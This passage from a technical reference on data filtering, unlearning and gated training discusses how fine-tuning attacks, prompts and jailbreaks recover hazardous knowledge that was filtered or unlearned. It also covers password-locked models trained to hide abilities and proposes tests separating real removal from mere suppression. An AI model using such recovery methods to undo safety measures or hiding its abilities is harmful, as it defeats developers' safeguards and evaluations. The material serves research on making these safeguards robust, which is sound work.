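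This result and O'Brien and colleagues' are less opposed than they look. The largest protein model still hadn't caught up after 3,000 steps, or about 790 million tokens, which is more than twice the length of the attack in *Deep Ignorance*. That attack was also cheap, at about 50 dollars per run by Maiwald and colleagues' estimate, and they treat it as enough to reverse the filter. However, the filtered language models were still well below the unfiltered one when the attack ended, so nobody knows what a full recovery would have cost.

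The data available to the attacker probably explains much of the remaining difference. Public databases contain the missing protein sequences, and the main test measured how well the models predicted similar sequences. The biology questions in WMDP require specific facts, which an attacker's documents may mention once or not at all. O'Brien and colleagues argue that getting good data may be the main obstacle for an attacker, since the makers of WMDP reported spending over 200,000 dollars on their datasets and tests. Useful data on real weapons should be even harder to assemble.

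The effect of scale also differed between the studies. Maiwald and colleagues' larger protein models needed a larger share of their original number of training tokens to recover, while Rathi and Radford's larger language models needed a smaller share. This may be because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, whereas Rathi and Radford used more for larger models.

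### How little data can undo a filter

How fast a filtered model seems to recover also depends on the test. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed the most medical 20% of the tokens from a collection of educational web pages and trained a one-billion-parameter model on the rest. After fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the model predicted such papers as well as an ordinary model did. O'Brien and colleagues used about 3,000 times as many tokens without a full recovery.

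A model can't learn much medicine from 0.10 million tokens, perhaps a few dozen papers, so the model may mainly have learned how medical papers are written. An ordinary model trained on web pages wouldn't know that well either. Roland and colleagues' core data already included scientific papers, which may be why their larger filtered models improved only slightly under a longer attack.

Glarou and Jaggi's main result is that a model can be harder to retrain than one that never saw the private data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step of gradient ascent on some of the medical documents they had filtered out. Recovery then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size and was only threefold in their smallest model. The method harmed the model's knowledge of biology somewhat more than filtering alone did.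 Two million tokens is also still very little text for an attacker to find.

Making a capability harder to relearn isn't always better for a developer who wants to separate it and keep it. When relearning takes little training, it helps attackers, but it also makes it possible to add a private LoRA adapter to a filtered base. If a model were very hard to teach medicine, the developer's own medical adapter would presumably be hard to train too.

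### Working out what is missing

A model can infer some of the private capability without new data, as with the inferred facts in the NULL experiments. In a more detailed example, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered protein model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only. Its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap to the ordinary model. On another 16 sets of viral measurements, the same training closed only 33% of the gap. The ordinary model also improved with this training, so it stayed ahead. Still, filtering out every viral protein did not prevent a large gain on viral proteins from data the filter allowed.

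Scale AI describes similar concerns about Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA whose developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. Its joint research with Princeton and others found that harmful knowledge "may persist in the model's hidden layers" and that common techniques can recover it. "Persist" is an odd word here because, if the filter worked, the model must have learned this knowledge from other genomes.

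The more serious worry is that a model could reconstruct dangerous knowledge by reasoning, which a reader on the forum LessWrong raised with O'Brien when *Deep Ignorance* came out. A model trained without any text about bombs may still understand a request for a compact device that releases a lot of energy in under a second. It would answer using the same physics, chemistry and problem-solving skills it needs for legitimate work, so a developer couldn't prevent this without damaging those skills too.

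A model might be able to reason its way to knowledge that was left out of its training data, though this is an argument rather than an experimental result. WMDP mostly tests known facts, so a low score doesn't rule this out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved. It cites research in which language models inferred general knowledge from pieces of information in their training data. As models get better at reasoning, leaving a few documents out of the training data will be less reassuring.

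### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

A user can also put the missing knowledge back. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, illustrate this with a model that knows about cats and zebras but has perfectly forgotten tigers. It still knows what "big" and "striped" mean, because it needs them for zebras. If a user explains that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. In their notation,

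*M*(*x*) ≈ *M̂*(prompt + *x*),

where *M* is the original model, *M̂* is the model after unlearning, and *x* is a question about the forgotten subject.

The argument applies equally to a model that never trained on tigers, so better unlearning wouldn't help. The developer could also remove "striped", but that would damage the model's knowledge of zebras. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs, though they expect these filters to have limits too.

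The argument is supported by examples rather than experiments, and the examples favour it because one sentence is enough to define a tiger. The user also has to know the definition. A skill that people learn through thousands of examples would be harder to put in a prompt, although a model with search tools could look up far more than a user could type.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use information supplied in the prompt. They had another model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no defence held up when the model was both fine-tuned and given the abstract. The researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract, so the test shows that a filtered model can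 find an answer in a passage, but not whether it could plan a laboratory project from a library of papers.

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues suggested that this weakness might not matter much, because anyone with a search tool could find the information without the model. O'Brien (2026) calls this a mistake that came from thinking of models as chatbots. For example, O'Brien can already program but still gets a lot of help from AI agents that run experiments. O'Brien considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models and worries that the 2025 paper's picture of it was "too rosy".

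The same weakness could be useful in a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep dual-use knowledge in a database and let a filtered model consult it only for trusted users. The private part would then be outside the network, so ordinary access control could withhold it from everyone else. This should work well for facts, but less well for skills that a model acquires only through training.

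### Which capabilities can be labelled

Filtering and gated training both need labels, which are hard to get right even for weapons. Chen and colleagues' most accurate classifier identified harmful documents almost perfectly in a test on artificial examples. But when they used it to double-check documents flagged by a classifier that uses less compute, the combined filter slightly raised the model's score on weapons questions. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

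Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in random labeling errors made filtering much less effective. They also point out that their classifier finds text *about* medicine, which may not be the same as text that makes a model better at medicine. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from scraps of French quoted in its English training documents. A filter that judged whole documents would have let those scraps through.

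Facts and fields of study are easier to label than behaviour, because they have their own vocabulary and come from a fairly small part of the data. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than ordinary models. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which don't depend on particular knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

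Cybersecurity is somewhere in between, because it has its own vocabulary but depends heavily on ordinary programming. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed hacking material from the text for a later stage of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training and from its reinforcement learning tasks, where a model practises and receives rewards for success. It left general coding in both. The model kept most of its hacking ability and, according to The Indian Express, outperformed its predecessor. The filter may have missed some of the material, or general coding may have taught the model most of what it needed. The published scores can't distinguish these explanations.

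Labels probably can't separate planning, persuasion and general reasoning from the rest of the training data. Even a recipe contains a plan, and a letter asking for a refund contains persuasion. Removing every such text would leave a developer with little to train on, and routing them all to a private module would move most of the model there. The developer could label something narrower, such as scripts for telephone fraud, and keep those in a module. But the core would still learn persuasion from refund letters, and a user could describe the fraud in the prompt. The filtering experiments described here haven't tested this argument either, since they all used subjects with recognisable content.

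## What evidence would tell exclusion from extraction?

The best evidence comes from retraining the network alongside a baseline trained on filtered data. With the private part switched off, a network may answer virology questions badly whether the developer has extracted the capability or only excluded some coordinates, but the two cases should differ in how much training the network needs to answer them well again.

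### Two predictions

If the developer has only excluded the declared coordinates, those coordinates don't affect the output, but the rest of the network may still compute the private capability, as the XOR network did, or regain it after a little fine-tuning.

If the developer has extracted the capability, the rest of the network should behave like a model that never saw the private data, even after an attacker fine-tunes both with the same data and compute. Switching the private part back on should restore the capability to about the level of an ordinary model. The network should keep its general abilities throughout, because a ruined network would also fail virology questions.

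Let *C*(*M*) be the least training that brings a network *M* up to a chosen level of private capability. Extraction predicts

*C*(network without its private part) ≈ *C*(filtered baseline).

*C* cannot be predicted from exclusion alone, and it is zero for the XOR network. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that researchers use the term "machine unlearning" too loosely, proposes a similar standard. By that standard, the data still influence an unlearned model if harmless fine-tuning brings back the forgotten information in that model but not in one retrained without the data.

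The table lists the main tests, roughly from weakest to strongest as evidence of extraction.

| Test | What a pass supports | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Execution logs and changes to the private values | The private part did not affect the output | Exclusion has failed |
| Benchmark accuracy, compared with the filtered baseline | The network doesn't display the capability on these questions | Some of the capability is still usable |
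| Linear and nonlinear probes, compared with the filtered baseline | These probes find no extra information in the activations | The activations still contain information about the answers |
| Fine-tuning on some facts and testing others | This attack can't uncover the tested facts | The network still stored some of them |
| Relearning cost, compared with the filtered baseline | The network kept little that makes relearning easier | The network kept something useful |
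| Restoring the private part | The private part supplies what the rest lacks, if the rest passed the relearning test | The private part doesn't carry the whole capability |

### Logs, benchmarks and probes

Execution logs work best alongside tests that change the private values. A log records whether a private expert ran. Replacing the private values with zeros, random numbers or very large numbers can reveal an effect on the output that the log doesn't record, perhaps through a shared rescaling step or a cache.

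Huang and Singh also switched access on, off and on again, and the results from their DeepSeek model are strong evidence of exclusion. Its answers without access were identical to the public model's, and its answers after access returned were identical to the first authorised ones.

A benchmark score is hard to interpret without the score of a filtered model, one trained without the private data. Suppose an ordinary model answers 65% of virology questions correctly, a filtered model answers 40%, and guessing would give 25%. A network that scores 40% with its private part off has lost about as much as filtering would have removed. One that scores 25% has lost more than the missing data would explain, so something has probably suppressed its answers or damaged it, even though the lower score may look safer.

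Roland and colleagues found that MaxEnt seemed to remove more of the capability than filtering did, but a little fine-tuning restored most of it.

*Position* recommends testing abilities the model probably learned from the private data, using tasks that don't reuse prompts from the forget set. A model might fail to recite a virology paper but still apply its method to a new problem.

Probes can find answers that the model doesn't give, but they use only the activations that a particular prompt produces. Knowledge can be stored in the weights without appearing in those activations. For example, probes on models treated with RMU have had low accuracy even though jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) could still extract the knowledge.

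A nonlinear probe can find more than a linear one, but it can also learn some of the subject from its own training examples. The tester should therefore train the same probe on the filtered baseline and measure the difference. The masking gap that Vanagas and colleagues use compares a probe with the model's own answers, so it can't detect knowledge that neither reveals.

### Fine-tuning on some facts and testing others

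Fine-tuning is a stronger test than probing, but it can teach a model the facts it is supposed to uncover. Deeb and Roger avoided this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) by fine-tuning on one set of facts and testing the model on another.

They begin with a definition of removal. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final weights should give no clue to which year is right. In symbols, where θ is the original weights, *U* is the unlearning method and *Y* is the answer,

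*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0,

meaning that the unlearned weights contain no information about *Y*. Nobody can easily measure this directly, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with an attack. They apply unlearning to a collection of independent facts and split it at random into two sets, called A and B here. The attacker fine-tunes the model on A and then asks about B.

Learning A should not teach B, because the facts in A give no clue to those in B. In one of their datasets, Aidan Li was born in 1965 and Alla Nelles in 1936. Both years are random, so nobody could work out one from the other. The attacker computes new weights *W*′ from the unlearned weights *W*, the facts in A and some unrelated random numbers. A computation can't create information about *Y* that its inputs lack, so if *W* and A together contain none,

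*I*(*W*′; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*W*, A; *Y*) = 0.

On a question with four equally likely options, the attacker's model should then be right about 25% of the time. If it does much better on B, the unlearned weights must have contained some of the answers.

Training on A can uncover stored answers to B because unlearning often hides both sets in the same way. In the earlier example of an unlearned network, a topic detector *t*(*x*) overrode the correct answer scores *a*(*x*). Fine-tuning on A tends to weaken the detector, which also stops it from overriding the correct scores for B.

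Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, with three datasets of facts it had learned in pretraining. One covered the years of twentieth-century events, one came from the general knowledge test MMLU, and one was a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. For a fourth dataset, they fine-tuned the model on random birthdays. For each dataset, A had 628 questions and B had 157.

They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers, limiting the loss of general accuracy to 5%. Unlearning used ordinary sentences, while the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions. They measured the result as

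recovery rate = accuracy on B of the unlearned model after the attack / accuracy on B of the original model after the same attack.

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every unlearning method on all three pretraining datasets. On the dataset of years, the attack still recovered much of the unlearned information even when RMU was strong enough to cut general accuracy to 25%.

The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70% and the unlearned one 61.6%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have kept 81% of the original's advantage over guessing, which is still most of the knowledge.

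On birthdays, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the rates for the other two methods fell below 35%. As a control, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and trained it on A. Its best accuracy on B was 31.2%. If the original model scored close to 100%, a model that knew nothing about B would have a recovery rate of about 31%. The two lower rates are close to what complete removal would produce.

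This is some of the better evidence that unlearning can remove facts, but the model had learned these facts through fine-tuning, a short final stage of training. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They warn that tests using fine-tuned facts may overestimate how well unlearning works on pretrained knowledge. The same caution applies to TOFU, which also uses fine-tuning to teach the model about invented authors.

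A small flaw in the data can change the conclusion. In an earlier version of the birthday dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different years, and the attack recovered the facts. After Deeb and Roger corrected the names, the attack no longer recovered most of the facts that had been unlearned with gradient difference or random wrong answers.

They also tested a case where they knew the facts were still present. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of the model, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten birthdays and was 82% on other people's. The attack quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83%. The attack can therefore expose facts that are hidden only for particular people, at least in this artificial case.

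Passing the test doesn't prove removal, because each fact could have its own hiding mechanism in a different part of the network, and training on A might then leave the mechanisms for B untouched. Independent questions are also hard to find. Deeb and Roger's strict filter kept only 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP.

Later researchers have adopted the design. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses it on the dataset of years and on WMDP. It compares methods at points where their accuracy before the attack is almost the same, because the gain from the attack can otherwise be misleading. A model that rises from 30% to 50% gains more than one that rises from 45% to 55%, but the second ends with more forbidden knowledge. El Feghali and colleagues' attack on their invented biographies had the same design.

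### Measuring relearning cost

The held-out-facts test doesn't work for a skill such as coding, or for virology as a whole, because learning part of a subject helps with the rest. The tester has to measure instead how much training it takes to bring the capability back. Deeb and Roger point out that this number means little without a baseline.

In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), a model took 820 steps to regain 90% of its original performance after the paper's own unlearning method, compared with 290 after a version of NPO. The slower relearning would suggest removal only if a model trained on filtered data also needed about 820 steps. Shilov and colleagues made this comparison in their Wikipedia experiment by also counting the steps that filtered models needed.

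The tester also has to give each network the same amount of training. *BLUR* (2025) reported that relearning data closer to the forgotten topic restored more of it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) points out that the comparison fixed the number of passes through each dataset, so larger datasets produced more updates. Moderately relevant data also overtook highly relevant data after two steps of training, so a single measurement at an arbitrary point could support either ranking.

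Relearning can be slow even when the knowledge is still present, because some methods deliberately make fine-tuning difficult. Deeb and Roger tried their attack on a model treated with one such method, RepNoise. After an extensive search for good training settings, the attack worked as well as it did on the original model. A tester should therefore try many settings and use the result from the most successful one. It also helps to measure how quickly the network learns an unrelated new subject. If that is slow too, the network may be hard to train on anything.

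### Elicitation and teaching

A more general approach is to measure how much information fine-tuning adds to a model. *Elicitation* brings out an ability the model already has, while *teaching* gives it a new one. The type of training doesn't show which of these has happened. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) notes that training on good examples can add new behaviour, and that reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more likely.

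Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a measure called *excess description length* (EDL):

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) − *n* × *L*_test.

The sum is the model's total error on the *n* training examples, with each error measured just before the model learns from that example. *L*_test is the finished model's average error on new examples. When errors are measured in bits, EDL estimates how much information the model learned from the training data that also helps it on new data.

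Suppose a model trains on 1,000 questions with four options each. Its loss is 2 bits per answer when it guesses and averages 0.2 bits once training is finished. If the model already has the ability, its loss might stay at 2 bits for ten questions and then drop to 0.2, so EDL is 10 × (2 − 0.2) = 18 bits. If the model has to learn the subject and its loss falls steadily over all 1,000 questions, the average during training is 1.1 bits and EDL is 1,000 × (1.1 − 0.2) = 900 bits. EDL is higher in the second case because the model had to learn much more to reach the same final loss.

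If the answers are random, nothing the model learns helps with new questions. Its error on them stays at 2 bits, and EDL is about zero. The same happens with independent facts that the model never stored. A low EDL therefore suggests elicitation only if performance on new questions has also improved a lot.

Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to fall steadily as the dataset grows if training elicits an existing ability, but to rise at first if training teaches a new one. They report support for this in several model families. In one experiment, they first taught a model multiplication in another notation. Training on the target task then looked like elicitation, and the information needed fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is good evidence that EDL depends on what a model has already learned, because the researchers changed the model's prior training themselves.

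*Bits That Count*, which reports these experiments, finds that a few bits from a single example sometimes unlock much of a model's best performance. EDL depends on the training algorithm, so a tester should use the same one for every model. Learning the format of an answer can also distort the result, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

Another approach limits how many parameters the attacker can change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

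A tight limit makes it hard for the attacker to insert the missing knowledge. A hundred 16-bit parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits, while the answers to WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions take up to 3,974 bits. If an attacker restored nearly all of those answers by changing a hundred parameters, most of the information must already have been in the model. The soft tokens discussed earlier have far more room to store answers.

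Measurements that need fewer resources than an attack may help a developer decide which models to attack first. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) measures how accessible forgotten answers are before any attack. Across the unlearned models it tested, those with more accessible answers tended to recover in fewer steps (rank correlation −0.70) and to recover somewhat more knowledge (+0.35). The measure didn't predict which facts would return, so it can't replace the attack.

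The tester also needs to know that the attack can find hidden abilities. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide abilities unless the prompt contains a password. According to a forum summary of the paper, fine-tuning was the best way to uncover these abilities without the password, and adjusting the models' activations wasn't effective. Such models are useful controls, because if an attack can't uncover an ability known to be hidden in one model, its failure on another model doesn't show that the ability is absent there.

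### Restoring the private part

Turning the private part back on tests whether it carries the capability, but the result is informative only if the rest of the network has already passed the relearning test. If a gate is added to an ordinary model after training, reopening it always restores the capability, because that gives back the original model.

The private part may also be just a switch, like Ye and Cui's flag for dogs. A relearning test should expose this, because the rest of the network would need very little training to write about dogs again.

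The tester should also try a private part of the same size that has learned nothing. Huang and Singh did this with untrained copies of their private experts, which scored 46.7% on the external tool-use test, slightly below the public model. The trained experts' gain therefore came from what they had learned. The public model already had some of this capability, and the trained experts improved on it.

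Restoration should help mainly on the private subject. When Roland and colleagues removed a GRAM module, error rose mainly on a small number of tokens specific to that subject. We would expect this if the module held specialised knowledge and the core held the grammar.

The test is much simpler for a LoRA adapter on a filtered base. Detaching the adapter leaves the filtered baseline itself, so if the labels were right, the detached model and the baseline must need the same amount of retraining to relearn the capability. The developer then only needs to check that the adapter supplies the capability.

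### An experiment with four arms

The following experiment is this reference's own proposal. It compares four ways of making the same part of a network private:

- *Later gate:* train an ordinary model on all the data, find the neurons that matter most to the private subject, and delete them.
- *Gated training:* train on the same data with reserved neurons for the private subject, then delete those neurons.
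- *Filtered training:* replace the private data with the same amount of general text, and leave the reserved neurons unused.
- *Random gate:* take the ordinary model from the first arm and delete randomly chosen neurons.

All the networks should start at the same size and train on the same number of tokens with the same compute. The tester deletes equally many neurons from each layer, then gives every network the same short repair on general text. The random gate shows how much of the effect comes from deleting any neurons. This control is necessary because Vanagas and colleagues achieved reasonable suppression even when they searched for profiles using the dials they expected to be least selective.

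The private data should include a broad subject, such as virology, and invented facts that nobody could infer. The attacker receives only the weights that remain after deletion and tries the same range of training settings on every network. The attacker then trains each network on half of the invented facts, and the tester asks it about the other half. For virology, the tester measures how many training tokens each network needs to perform almost as well as the ordinary model.

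The table gives possible relearning costs in millions of tokens. All of these numbers are invented.

| Later gate | Gated training | Filtered training | Random gate | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 40 | 0.5 | Gated training removed virology from the rest of the network; the later gate mostly left it there |
| 37 | 38 | 40 | 0.5 | Both methods removed virology |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 0.5 | Both methods left useful knowledge of virology in the rest of the network |
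| 2 | 38 | 40 | 2 | The later gate did no better than deleting random neurons |
| 36 | 38 | 40 | 35 | The attack was too weak, or deletion made the ordinary model hard to train |

In the first row, the gated network needs 95% as much training as the filtered one, while the network with the later gate needs only 5%. After training on half of the invented facts, the gated and filtered networks should do no better than guessing on the rest, while the network with the later gate should recover many of them. If restoring the reserved neurons also raised virology performance to the ordinary model's level, the gated network would meet both requirements for extraction.

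The result in the second row would count against the view that a gate must be present during training. It would show that a developer can find and remove a private capability after ordinary training, at least for this subject and model size.

Detecting a small difference takes repeated runs. Suppose three filtered networks need 37, 40 and 43 million tokens, and three gated ones need 36, 38 and 40 million. The averages differ by 2 million, but the filtered networks differ from one another by up to 6 million, so the gated networks might have kept a little virology or none. The tester should therefore decide beforehand how close the averages must be, for example that the gated networks need at least 80% as many tokens as the filtered ones, and run enough repetitions to tell whether they do.

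Several published studies contain parts of this experiment. Roland and colleagues come closest. They compare ordinary, gated and filtered training and apply the same fine-tuning attack to each, but their main comparisons include neither a gate added later to the ordinary model nor a random gate. Vanagas and colleagues have gates added later and a search that starts from random dials, but no gated or filtered pretraining. Huang and Singh have a gate and an untrained control, but no filtered arm, because all their Qwen comparisons start from the same ordinary model. The forum post *Probing Knowledge Recovery in Unlearned Models* includes random controls, but no gated or filtered arm, because it studies six unlearned versions of one Llama model.

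Completing Roland and colleagues' design would take little extra compute. Both missing arms start from an ordinary model, and the team has already trained one at every size in the study.
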